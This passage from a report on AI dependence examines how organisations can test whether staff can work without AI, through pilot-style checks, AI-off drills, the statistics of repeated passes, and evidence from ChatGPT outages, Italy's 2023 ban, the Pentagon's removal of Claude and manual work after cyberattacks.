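Pilots' regular checks have this problem. Landman (2018) notes that the checks must use standardised scenarios, which makes them fairly predictable, and that research suggests the skills pilots learn this way are "brittle". *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* reports an earlier experiment in which 20 airline pilots practised recovering from stalls in a simulator and then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once thinking they were about to test something else. When the stall surprised them, the share of pilots who met each of four criteria for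 a correct recovery fell by 25 to 50 percent. Fourteen of the 20 met fewer criteria than when they had expected the stall, and none met more. All of them still recovered the aircraft without a dramatic loss of height.

The auditor can make the test harder to rehearse by choosing the officers that morning and drawing claims at random from the past year, without excluding the awkward ones. Landman concluded that unpredictable and varied training helps pilots cope with unexpected situations, so the benefits of the February refresher might last longer if it also covered a mixture of claims.

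New recruits are the hardest to assess because they have no earlier results. Suppose an officer who joined last year settles 12 claims a day unaided. The auditor can't tell whether AI has stopped the officer from learning or whether 12 is normal after a year in the job. The officer's everyday output won't help, because it is produced with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that a programmer who uses AI to avoid practice and one who uses it to practise better can produce the same AI-assisted work while differing in skill. The study followed 10,419 users of a programming website from 2018 to 2025, and its results suggest that competitions that ban AI help to tell the two apart.

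*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the wider problem the stock–formation gap. The data that organisations collect about AI are much better at showing how people use the skills they have than how they acquire new ones. The benefits office may have plenty of data on how its experienced officers use AI but none on whether its recruits are learning to manage without it.

Old training records would help, if the office still has them. If they show, for example, that recruits in 2021 settled 18 claims a day after their first year, 12 is a bad sign. Without such records, the office could create a comparison group, as the Turkish experiment did. Each year it could train a few randomly chosen recruits without AI for their first six months, then give everyone who joined that year the same unaided test. Five or six people a year is too few for a firm conclusion, so the office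 would have to combine several years' results. It would also need to start while it still has officers who can teach the work without AI.

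## Running manual drills and AI-off exercises

The auditor estimated that the benefits office's 24 practised officers could settle 480 claims a day without AI. That estimate came from testing people one at a time, so it can't show what happens when all of them need the same supervisor and the same out-of-date manual on the same morning. An AI-off exercise can show this because the staff have to do the work together.

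Exercises range from a conversation in a meeting room to switching off a live service without warning the people who run it. The more realistic ones give stronger evidence, but they cost more and can harm users. For the benefits office, they might compare like this:

| Exercise | Cost | Danger to claimants | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Eight managers for a morning | None | Missing plans, and people whom two plans both rely on |
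| Simulator | Weeks to build a copy of the case system, then a day per team | None | How fast and accurately a team works, including in rare emergencies |
| Working in parallel with AI | Staff time on claims that the AI also settles | Very small | How people's decisions on today's claims compare with the AI's |
| Partial live switch-off | One team for a week | Small, since the AI can take the claims back | Whether a team can handle real claimants |
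| Full live switch-off | The whole office for a day or more, plus a backlog | Serious if it lasts too long | Whether the office can reach its minimum service level |
| Unannounced live switch-off | The same, plus some of the staff's goodwill | Highest | Whether the people on duty that day can do it unprepared |

### From a conversation to a live switch-off

Discussion exercises are good at revealing missing plans. In a workshop described in *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity*, clinicians talked through failures of hospital technology. They recalled the chaos of switching to paper prescribing at night during earlier failures, with little leadership and no clear protocol. A hospital can start fixing such problems the next day, and the discussion puts no patients at risk. But participants can say they would do the work by hand without having to show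 that they can.

In a simulator, people have to do the work themselves, though often on a very small scale. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a drill at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea in July 2024. Sixty staff took seven imaginary outpatients through a virtual copy of the hospital during a simulated outage of its main information system. All seven got from registration to payment, in 25 to 47 minutes each. The drill shows that the steps work, but it gives almost no evidence of how they would work at the real hospital's volume, which is typically 3,500 outpatient visits a day. The staff also had an emergency prescription program, so the drill was partly a test of substitute software.

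Simulators are most useful for situations too dangerous to create on a real ward. Bae and colleagues cite a German exercise in which 20 intensive-care nurses watched actors playing patients while a simulated cyberattack altered the monitor readings. Only about 60% of the nurses noticed a problem with the equipment.

A simulator can also show that one ability is declining even when others don't. *Medication Safety Amid Technological Change* tested nurses on the same kinds of task before and after a hospital changed its record system. The nurses held steady or improved on most tasks, but on the one involving system downtime, successes fell to a third of their previous level. Only about nine nurses took part in the last round, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Still, a hospital that tested only everyday tasks would have missed it.

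Drills often simulate a long outage in a few hours to save time. *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) reports that the university hospital in Ulm, Germany, rehearsed 72 hours of complete IT failure in three hours on 17 May 2022. The paper concludes that departments should expect to fall to between a third and a quarter of their normal output. The blood bank, which still worked mainly on paper, was the most resilient unit. A three-hour drill doesn't reproduce how tired staff would be by the third night, so actual output could well be lower.

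In a parallel exercise, the benefits office could have ten officers settle a sample of today's claims without seeing the AI's answers, while claimants still receive the AI's decisions. The office could then compare both sets of decisions with those of an experienced reviewer, which would also show whether the AI had got worse without anyone noticing. The main weakness is that the officers may take less care or more time than usual because their decisions don't affect the claims.

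A partial live switch-off tests staff under real conditions. Suppose six practised officers take 120 real claims a day for a week with AI off, while everyone else works normally. They have to deal with missing documents and angry phone calls, and if they fall behind, their claims go back to the AI. Multiplying their output by ten would be a poor estimate of the whole office's capacity. Most of the other officers are out of practice, and the six may have done well because the office's most experienced people were free to help them.

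Only a full live switch-off tests everybody at once. In the nearest published example, which removed the internet rather than AI, an operations group of the Missouri Air National Guard worked for four days in May without internet, GPS, telephones or networked printers. Crane describes the exercise in *Missouri Airmen Go Analog in Cyber Attack Simulation*. Crews planned flights from printed maps as if there were no wind, then read the real wind from the aircraft's own instruments. They watched for light signals from the control tower, and some airmen walked to other buildings to ask about cargo. Two aircraft still completed four airdrops safely. The organisers kept real emergency communications running throughout, and any live exercise should do the same. Crane gives no figures for delays or errors, so we know that the unit could still fly its missions but not how many more it could have flown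 normally.

Planned maintenance can provide a live test at little extra cost. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes how a hospital with 1,936 inpatients shut down its main information system for about 90 minutes to upgrade it. Staff issued 22 prescriptions through an emergency program, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to carry out. But the hospital had warned every department and scheduled the shutdown for 2:00 to 3:30 a.m. An office that has to take its AI down for an upgrade could measure how much work its staff complete without it, preferably during working hours.

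An unannounced switch-off would show who turns up and whether they know what to do. No organisation appears to have published an account of doing this with AI. A surprise exercise doesn't have to involve live work, though. At Ulm, only one or two people from each department helped with the planning, and the rest went into the drill unprepared. The benefits office could call 20 officers into a test room one morning without notice and give them old claims to process without AI.

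### The 72-hour test

Under one proposal from the AI safety field, an institution would pass if it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, starting this week. Staff could use only non-AI tools and would have to keep errors within limits agreed beforehand. The evidence would include how long a team takes to reach safe manual control, how many errors it makes without AI, and what share of staff have ever taken part in an AI-off drill.

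The proposal distinguishes real fallbacks from fake ones. An institution has a real fallback if it has written down when AI must hand over to people, everyone knows who can switch the AI off, staff have drilled the procedure, and leaders have watched a team keep the work within safe limits. A fake fallback exists only in slide decks and risk registers, and the people responsible for it expect to "just switch to manual" but have never tried.

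Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, makes the same distinction for banks and insurers, and argues that a fallback which is documented but not resourced "is not a control". In one of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces its rule-based program for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model and scraps the old program. Its risk register may still list manual review as the fallback, but Shelby would call that fallback "fictional". The invented bank has kept its old screening program, but it has only 40 investigators for the work of 400, so about nine tenths of its fallback is not resourced.

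The proposal's main example is an invented emergency at a chemical plant, meant as an exercise that plants should run. In the scenario, AI has for three years chosen the settings for a high-pressure distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, and sorted the alarms. Then it starts to recommend more aggressive settings. The column begins to oscillate, alarms contradict each other, and the cybersecurity team sees suspicious activity in the software that runs the AI. The operators declare an emergency and turn the AI off.

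The plant's automatic safety systems are separate from the AI and can bring the column to a safe state within seconds, so the plant doesn't explode. But the column is hard to run. The screen that summarised the safety margins has gone, the alarm list is full of unimportant alarms, newer staff don't know the normal manual settings, and the neighbouring units fall out of step. One junior operator has seen the column run without the AI only in training slides. The team expected to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes but finds it could take considerably longer.

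Nobody has run this exercise, so it doesn't show how long a real crew would need. It is more useful as a list of things to check in advance, such as whether the normal settings are printed anywhere. Under the proposal, plants would set a target, such as a stable column within 30 minutes, and test in a simulator whether they can meet it.

Three days is a sensible length for a drill at a plant or a hospital because it is long enough for the first serious problems to appear. In a drill at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital group, managers found that by the third day without the record system they had to ask whether it was still safe to see patients, because test results that doctors couldn't reach were piling up. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage* also reports that one of the group's hospitals found it needed a plan for extra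 staff in a longer outage.

But some losses an institution might face would last much longer than 72 hours. Pfenninger and colleagues cite an estimate that the average cyberattack on a health system leaves patients without adequate care for 19 days, and a reversal would last far longer. The benefits office's claimants can wait 14 days, so passing a 72-hour drill would mean little without a daily count of the urgent claims settled.

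### How to run one

An exercise should begin with whatever would cause a real switch-off, so that staff practise noticing it. The chemical-plant proposal suggests three kinds of trigger: faults in the AI or its data, a process getting close to its safety limits, and an experienced operator's sense that something is wrong. The hardest problem to notice is an AI system that keeps answering on time while its answers get worse. Shelby advises firms to decide in advance how much worse they will let the answers get. The benefits office might decide to switch off if reviewers find more than two wrongful refusals in a sample of 100 claims. In an exercise, the organiser could add five wrongful refusals to a test sample and time how long staff take to act.

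The person who orders the switch-off should hold a role that is always staffed. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, guidance gives the administrator on duty, typically the nursing supervisor, the authority to declare a hospital computer downtime, and calls for manual procedures to start within two hours. In the chemical-plant proposal, the operator at the console can turn the AI off without waiting for a distant AI team. The shift supervisor decides how long it stays off, and the cybersecurity staff investigate but can't veto an urgent safety decision. After a simulated outage at UHN, a Canadian hospital group, participants said one of the main lessons was to declare the emergency early. People will hesitate to declare one early if they expect to be blamed for a false alarm.

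*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article about who may halt AI agents, argues that a regulator with the power to order an AI system to stop should have a plan for acting without that system. The people running an exercise need such a plan too. If the office's AI assistant holds the emergency phone list, they need to find that out on the day of a drill.

Before starting, the organisers should write down which AI systems they will disable and which they will leave on, and then check that the switches work. They also need numerical rules for when to stop. The benefits office might end an exercise if any urgent claim has waited seven days, or if an hourly sample shows more wrongful refusals than a set limit. Somebody with no stake in the result should have the power to stop the exercise. If that person stops it, the office must record a failure, because leaving out abandoned drills would make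 its record look better than it is.

While the AI is off, observers should measure at least these four things:

- *Time to safe manual control*: how long after the switch-off the team reaches the minimum pace, with errors inside the limit, and stays there.
- *Output*: urgent claims settled each hour, since a daily total can hide a lost morning.
- *Errors*: wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, counted separately.
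- *Backlog*: claims waiting when the AI returns, with the age of the oldest urgent one.

Errors are the hardest to count because serious ones are rare. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) suggests planting known errors in cases already checked for other errors. It also advises counting false alarms, because a fraud investigator who blocks every payment will catch every fraud but also stop every legitimate payment.

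Judging by their economic model, the first hours of an interruption could be much worse than the later ones. An organisation with a very good automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, so it has little reason to keep its people in practice. When the checker first fails, they catch only 21.5%. They catch 36.2% one period later and 71.5% after ten periods. An organisation with a worse checker catches 75.0% at the start of an interruption, because its people had more to do beforehand. These figures come from a simulation with made-up units of time, but they are another reason to record the start separately, as in the audit.

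Staff can also be more cautious while the AI is off, and an exercise is a good time to measure the effects. In the same model, raising the allowed false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% of sound cases increases the starting figure from 21.5% to 50.6%. At the invented bank, which handles 200,000 payments a day, this would mean stopping roughly 40,000 good payments a day instead of 10,000, when its investigators can check only 2,000.

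When the AI comes back, the office should count the backlog before letting the AI clear it or calling the drill a success. Under the chemical-plant proposal, engineers would find the cause of a real fault before the AI got its authority back. The AI would then return only as an adviser, while people kept running the plant and compared its recommendations with their own choices. An office could also do this for a day or two after a drill, which would give it some parallel working.

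The last job is to repair faults, which can begin during preparation for the drill. Pfenninger and colleagues considered the eight months of preparation at Ulm more valuable than the drill itself. During those months, the share of units with a written plan for an IT failure rose from 1.7% to 86.7%. Many repairs are cheap. One Johns Hopkins hospital, for instance, needed a list of its doctors' mobile numbers. Each fault should have an owner and a deadline, and the office should test the repair with staff other than those who found the fault.

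### Few organisations have switched off AI

Nearly all of these exercises took away computers or communications in general. Published exercises that switch off AI in particular are hard to find, even in 2026.

The clearest example is *AI Play/Pause Days*, a guide from the software company Atlassian to spending one day using AI as much as possible and another without it. It is based on a trial with about 120 people. On the day without AI, more than 80% felt the urge to ask it something, and nearly one in four reached for it without thinking, so telling people not to use AI may not be enough to stop them during a drill. The trial was about work habits, though. Atlassian asked people how they felt and whether they better understood when to use AI, but it published no count of work done or mistakes made. The guide also lets teams keep any AI feature that is impractical to turn off.

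Technology departments often test recovery by shutting systems down on purpose, but the replacement is usually another machine. Stanford University IT's *UIT Annual Disaster Recovery Exercise* describes how the university moves important computer services to backup systems every year and compares the recovery times with its targets. In a similar exercise in March 2026, the software firm Synthetic Users switched from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's in 38 minutes, against a target of two hours, according to its *Business Continuity Exercise 2026* (2026). This is good evidence that the firm can replace one company's models with another's, but the exercise didn't test whether anyone at the firm could do the models' work.

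Governments have also held AI exercises, but on responding to security incidents rather than operating without AI. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry for a four-hour discussion exercise about an attack involving an AI-enabled system. It was the federal government's first exercise with companies on AI security incidents. Participants in such an exercise learn whom to call and what information to share, but they could do both well without knowing how the affected service would run with the system turned off.

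The shortage matters most in banking, where AI often sorts large volumes of work before staff see it. American Banker's *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* doubts whether banks could run their manual procedures at scale with their current staff and skills. A partial switch-off at a few banks would begin to test this.

### What twelve passes prove

Suppose the benefits office has hired enough officers to have a chance of passing, runs an AI-off exercise every month for a year, and passes all twelve. Its managers might conclude that the fallback is reliable. If *p* is the chance that it fails on any one occasion, the chance of twelve passes in a row is (1 − *p*)¹². The highest failure rate that still fits the results, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

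$$(1-p)^{12} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22$$

The office could fail more than one time in five on average and still pass every monthly exercise for a year by luck. To rule out a failure rate above 5%, it would need 59 passes in a row, which would take nearly five years of monthly exercises. By then, many of the staff and probably all of the AI systems would be different.

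Even the 22% depends on the exercises being independent. If the office always tests the same volunteers on housing claims in a quiet week, the later passes add very little evidence to the first. In the worst case, the twelve exercises amount to one, and a single pass is compatible with a failure rate of 95%. If twelve offices picked at random from a large number each ran one exercise instead, and all passed, the 22% would be an upper limit on the share of offices that would fail.

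Recording the margin by which an office passes helps more than running more exercises. Suppose two offices must each settle at least 3,000 urgent claims to pass, and both pass twelve times. Their pass/fail records would be identical even if one always settled between 3,010 and 3,030 claims and the other at least 3,900. But the first office would fail if two of its officers were absent, since each settles 20 claims a day.

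Testing accuracy against a margin takes many cases. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases with an error and 100 without are enough to distinguish a team that catches half the errors from one that catches 90%. That sample is too small to detect a gradual loss of skill from one test to the next.

A perfect record can also mean that the exercises were too easy. The University of Georgia's *Your plan for the next system outage* warns that a recovery plan can pass an audit and still fail in a real outage. Participants at Johns Hopkins had more than four months to prepare, which they used to print phone lists and back up patient records. This made the hospitals safer, but it meant the drill measured their performance after months of preparation. The benefits office could run a small surprise exercise first, then prepare, then run the full one. Comparing the two results would show how much the preparation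 helped.

Organisers can also make a drill harder to rehearse for by varying what goes wrong. They might send the four most productive officers home at 9 a.m., or lock the cupboard where the manuals are kept. One Johns Hopkins hospital added unexpected problems during its drill and found gaps in communication that it had to fix. Managers will only allow this if they aren't penalised for failed drills, and those whose bonuses depend on the pass rate will make the exercises easier every year.

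### Withholding a better tool

A serious ethical objection to live exercises is that if AI does the job better than people, turning it off harms whoever needs the service that day. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019), in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, reported on a London intensive-care unit that had to move to paper when its computer system failed without warning. They found 26 medication errors and one omitted allergy among 47 patients. A planned exercise ought to be safer, since a hospital can bring in extra pharmacists to check the charts, but some of those errors could happen in any change to paper.

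The size of the harm depends on the service. At the benefits office, a one-day switch-off would mostly cause delay. With 42 of the original 60 officers sorting the queue, the other 18, if all were practised, could settle 360 of the 3,000 urgent claims, leaving 2,640 waiting. If the AI can settle 2,000 more claims a day than usual when it returns, and takes the urgent ones first, it will clear them in under two days, well within the 14 days that claimants can bear. As a rule, the length of the exercise plus the time needed to clear the backlog should be far shorter than the time to survive. The office should also hold back any refusal made during the exercise until somebody has checked it. *The Law of Stop* recommends a similar pause before an AI agent's irreversible actions take effect.

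Heart monitoring fails that rule because patients can come to harm within minutes. Suppose a hospital has ten dangerous heart rhythms a day, and the software misses one in 50 while staff without it miss one in ten. Turning the software off for a day would add 0.8 missed rhythms on average, and doing so every month would add nearly ten a year.

Those exercises might still save lives. Suppose unpractised staff would miss one dangerous rhythm in five, and practised staff one in ten. In a 30-day outage with 300 dangerous rhythms, practised staff would miss 30 fewer. If one exercise a year were enough to keep them practised, it would on average prevent more misses than it caused when the chance of such an outage is above about 3% a year. For monthly exercises, the chance would have to be above 32%. Nobody knows the real chance, so a hospital would struggle to justify monthly exercises, which would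 cause staff to miss about ten rhythms a year.

The hospital can avoid most of this choice by leaving the software running where the technicians can't see it. A senior nurse in another room watches its alerts and steps in when the technicians miss one. Patients keep nearly all the protection of the AI, and the hospital gets an exact count of the rhythms that the software caught and the technicians missed. The technicians will know they have backup, which might make them calmer or less careful. The hospital could test for that in a simulator, where it can also run the drill without the senior nurse.

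## What real outages and withdrawals show

A hospital that can't justify switching off its monitoring software every month can still learn from the days when the software fails on its own. AI services fail often. *AIDA*, a registry of AI outages (Wu, 2026), includes 709 disruptions that affected programmers' tools and lasted from one hour to a day. They occurred at 17 AI developers between January 2025 and October 2026. Over almost the same period, at least one of these developers was having such a disruption about 14% of the time.

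Nobody chooses the date of a real outage or prepares for it, so it avoids some of the weaknesses of a drill. But other things may change on the same day, and analysts have to separate their effects from those of losing AI.

### Comparing people who lost AI with people who kept it

Suppose a benefits office's AI fails on a snowy day, and the office settles 4,000 claims instead of its usual 10,000. A second office nearby, which also normally settles 10,000 claims but uses a different AI supplier, settles 9,000 that day. The snow probably reduced each office's total by about 1,000 claims, so the outage accounts for about 5,000 of the first office's 6,000-claim shortfall.

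Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If *A* is the output of the office that lost its AI and *B* is the output of the office that kept it, the loss due to the outage is

$$L = (A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{during}}) - (B_{\text{before}} - B_{\text{during}})$$

The days after the outage matter too. If the first office settles 4,000 more claims than the second over the rest of the week, most of the loss was only a delay.

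The calculation assumes that output at the two offices would have fallen equally that Tuesday if the AI had kept working. Nobody can observe that, but an analyst can check whether their output rose and fell together in earlier weeks, and can repeat the calculation for a Tuesday with no outage, which researchers call a placebo test. If the test also shows a large apparent loss, the second office is a poor comparison.

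The second office must also be unaffected by the outage. If claimants from the first office telephone the second instead, the second office's staff will have less time for their usual claims, and the outage will look less damaging in the comparison than it was.

A third problem arises when the AI fails for a reason that also affects the work. Most developers' status reports give no cause. Among the disruptions for which they gave one, Wu attributed 27% to failures at cloud providers and 19% to excess demand. A cloud failure might also take down the office's case system, and excess demand might mean that everybody was unusually busy that day.

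### Share trading during ChatGPT outages

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors relied on it. Lee reports in *Accounting for AI in the stock market* that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023.

The drop was larger for companies that had released news just before or during an outage, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). This makes coincidence less likely, because fresh news is what an investor would most want a chatbot to summarise. Prices also moved less in response to trades, which suggests fewer well-informed people were trading.

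The 6% drop is an average over all traders, including people who had never used ChatGPT. If ChatGPT users accounted for one fifth of trading and only they cut back, they traded 30% less. A small average effect can therefore hide heavy dependence among a few users, so an operator needs to know how many people were using the AI before it failed.

Later work found a drop of similar size among private investors. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) divided the trading day into five-minute intervals and estimated that these investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages. The result held when the paper excluded outages shorter than 30 minutes and days with news about the company, and a placebo test found no significant effect.

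Losing AI can also change which decisions people make. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that private investors' trades began to follow the opinions ChatGPT would give about company news almost immediately after its release, but stopped doing so during outages. A benefits office that settled its usual number of claims during an outage might likewise approve different people than it would have with AI, so it would need to compare the decisions as well as count them.

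None of this shows how well investors could manage without AI for long. Some may have been able to read the company's report themselves but preferred to wait an hour for ChatGPT to return. Cheng told Lee that people needn't fear one tool's outage shutting down the market, because the large institutions that drive it can use competing tools. If so, the market could withstand the loss of one tool, but those institutions would still be using AI.

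### Italy's ChatGPT ban

From 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. This gave researchers a longer absence to study, with a clear start and neighbouring countries for comparison.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) was among the first papers to use Italy's ChatGPT ban as a natural experiment. It compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

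That figure depended on a narrow measure of output, which was whether a programmer released a finished version of some software on a given day. Only about 2.4% did so on an average day. The fall appeared among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, but not among the rest. Broader measures, such as the amount of code submitted, showed no significant change in either group.

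Their later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced the first and reached a very different conclusion. Kreitmeir and Raschky expanded the sample to more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison, and counted a wider range of work over four working days before the ban and four after it began. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, though Italian programmers did become about a third less likely to close an "issue", usually a reported fault or a request for a change.

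In the first two working days without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these programmers down, though they could not rule out that it had merely distracted them. Readers of only the first version of the paper would have thought that losing ChatGPT halved a country's programming.

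Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, thought four days was too short because a programmer may take weeks to design, write and test something. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, and programmers took up fewer new programming languages. Novices had gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that they did better without it.

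The longer study is probably the better guide to a lasting withdrawal, since it includes work that programmers could put off for a few days but not for a month. But 16 weeks also leave more time for other differences between Italy and its neighbours to affect the result.

It is also unclear how many Italians gave up ChatGPT. Use of the anonymity network Tor jumped after the ban, as did Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, and the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still available. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound. Bonabi and colleagues tested for workarounds and concluded that these were unlikely to have changed the results much.

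*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, checked more directly whether people had stopped using AI. It ran financial analysts' writing through tests for AI-generated text and found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. This comparison is useful because news about a company affects both groups.

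### When coding tools fail

By 2025 programmers had tools that could write and test much longer pieces of software. Wu studied how outages of these tools affected traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain, who run automatic programs that profit from, for example, small price differences between exchanges. Because the blockchain records both the release of new trading programs and the trades that existing ones make, Wu could measure an outage's effect on building software separately from its effect on running it.

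On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 66% two days later and seemed to rise above normal the day after that, though this could be chance. Over the four days, releases were about 15% lower than they would otherwise have been (95% CI 0.1% to 30.6%). Existing programs kept trading on price differences at almost exactly the normal rate.

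Wu could not see which traders used which AI tools, so the evidence for a link to AI is indirect. But the number of traders releasing other kinds of software hardly changed on the same days, and accounting for cloud failures barely changed the results.

If public services work the same way, they could keep running during an AI outage, but nobody would be able to change them. For example, a benefits office's payment software might keep paying claimants for months without AI. But if Parliament changed the benefit rates, the office's programmers might no longer be able to update the software by themselves.

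Such studies can easily mislead, as one of Wu's results shows. When a borrower's collateral loses too much value, trading programs can repay part of the loan and take the collateral at a discount. These trades fell to between a quarter and a half of their normal level during outages. The drop may not mean that the programs need AI, because the number of such trades depends on how many loans go bad, and in some comparisons it was already low before the outages began. Results for a wider group of traders also changed with the choice of comparison days. Wu left the cause of the drop unresolved.

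Some workers may keep part of what AI taught them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose work Wu cites, found that customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months stayed faster even during outages, apparently because it had taught them better ways to do the job. An outage therefore doesn't necessarily slow staff to their pre-AI speed or below it.

### The Pentagon replaces Claude

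No government appears to have ordered all AI out of a large public service. The closest recent case is the removal of Anthropic's model Claude from American government systems.

Anthropic wanted contract terms restricting the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

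Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems took more than replacing the model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir, the software company that hosted Claude on secure military networks, as saying that models are simple to swap. But staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Users also had to learn a new model's weaknesses. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its successor made different ones.

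In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By 10 September, about 90% of the classified work had moved, according to Under Secretary Emil Michael (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

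The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, about seven months after the order and more than a month past the deadline. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that relays the BBC, attributes the delay to Claude being built into several systems. By then a federal appeals court had upheld the supply-chain designation (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Federal Times, 2026), so the withdrawal may well last.

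Claude's work went to another AI rather than to people, and this was largely true at defence contractors too. In Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, an investor said that ten of its companies had backed away from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it with another service.

The case is therefore good evidence about whether an AI system can be replaced with another, but very weak evidence about how much of its work people can still do. The military kept Claude while it prepared the replacements, and *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that it used Claude in the war after the order. If Anthropic had cut off access overnight, analysts might have had to do Claude's work themselves for at least a month. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much of that work they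 could have done.

Reliance on AI may even have grown. Michael told reporters that depending on one model had been a mistake and the remedy was to have several. One official told Vincent that they refused to look at any work staff hadn't run through AI at least once.

The Pentagon also missed a chance to measure how well its staff could work without AI. Its offices presumably changed models at different times, so it could have asked a few to work by hand for a week between models and compared their output with that of offices still using Claude.

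### Working by hand after a cyberattack

Cyberattacks provide more useful evidence about people taking over from failed systems than most AI outages do, because they can disable computers for weeks and leave no other software to switch to. Most of the systems lost in the four cases below were not AI.

| Case | How long | Output kept | Extra staff | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | Up to six hours to restore power; restricted operation for at least two months | Full supply once crews had closed the switches | Crews sent to substations | About 225,000 customers lost power |
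| Norsk Hydro, aluminium producer, March 2019 | Several weeks | Normal in smelting; about half at first in the worst-hit division | Office staff and some retired workers | Losses of hundreds of millions of kroner |
| Ireland's health service, May 2021 | Over four months to restore nearly all systems | Emergency care continued; outpatient appointments fell by up to 80% in some places | Overtime, and help from the armed forces | Delayed tests and treatment, including for cancer |
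| Brussels Airport, September 2025 | Several days | About 85% of departures on the first weekend, then roughly half | Extra check-in staff from airlines and contractors | Long queues and cancelled flights |

In Ukraine, attackers took control of operators' screens at three regional companies and switched off substations. They also damaged equipment needed to switch the substations back on remotely. The companies restored power within six hours because crews could drive to the substations and close the switches by hand. A company that had removed its manual switches or dismissed the crews would have taken far longer. Two months later, the operators were still working without some of their normal controls, so the length of the outage understates how long the companies needed people to fill in for those controls.

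A company-wide average would hide large differences in how well Norsk Hydro's units coped with the 2019 attack. Its smelters kept up normal production with more manual work. The division that shapes aluminium into products was back to 70 to 80% of normal after a week, but one of its units, which makes building systems, was still almost at a standstill. Some plants called back retired workers who remembered how to run the lines without computers. This worked because those workers were still fit and willing to come, and a company whose last experienced worker retired 20 years ago might find nobody who could help.

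The Irish case may be closest to what a benefits office would face, because so much of a hospital's work is finding and interpreting information. The health service shut down its computer systems to contain the attack, and doctors and nurses went back to paper. They could still examine patients but often couldn't see earlier scans or test results. Hospitals postponed many appointments and sent some cancer patients for radiotherapy at private hospitals, which the attack hadn't reached.

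At Brussels Airport, an attack on a supplier disabled the software that airlines use for check-in and boarding. Staff checked passengers in by hand, and the airport cancelled only about 75 of 491 departures over the first weekend. It credited the extra staff and the online check-in and self-service bag drops, which still worked. On Sunday, it asked airlines to cancel about half of Monday's 276 departures because the supplier could not yet deliver a secure version of the software. An observer with data from only the first day would have thought that the airport could manage by hand.

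### Why these cases can mislead

Most AI outages are too short to show how dependent a service is. The disruptions in Wu's registry lasted less than four hours on average, so people could often postpone their work until the AI returned. During the Italian ban and in the Pentagon case, people could also use other AI systems. The early studies of ChatGPT cover 2023, when it was only a few months old and few organisations had replaced staff with it.

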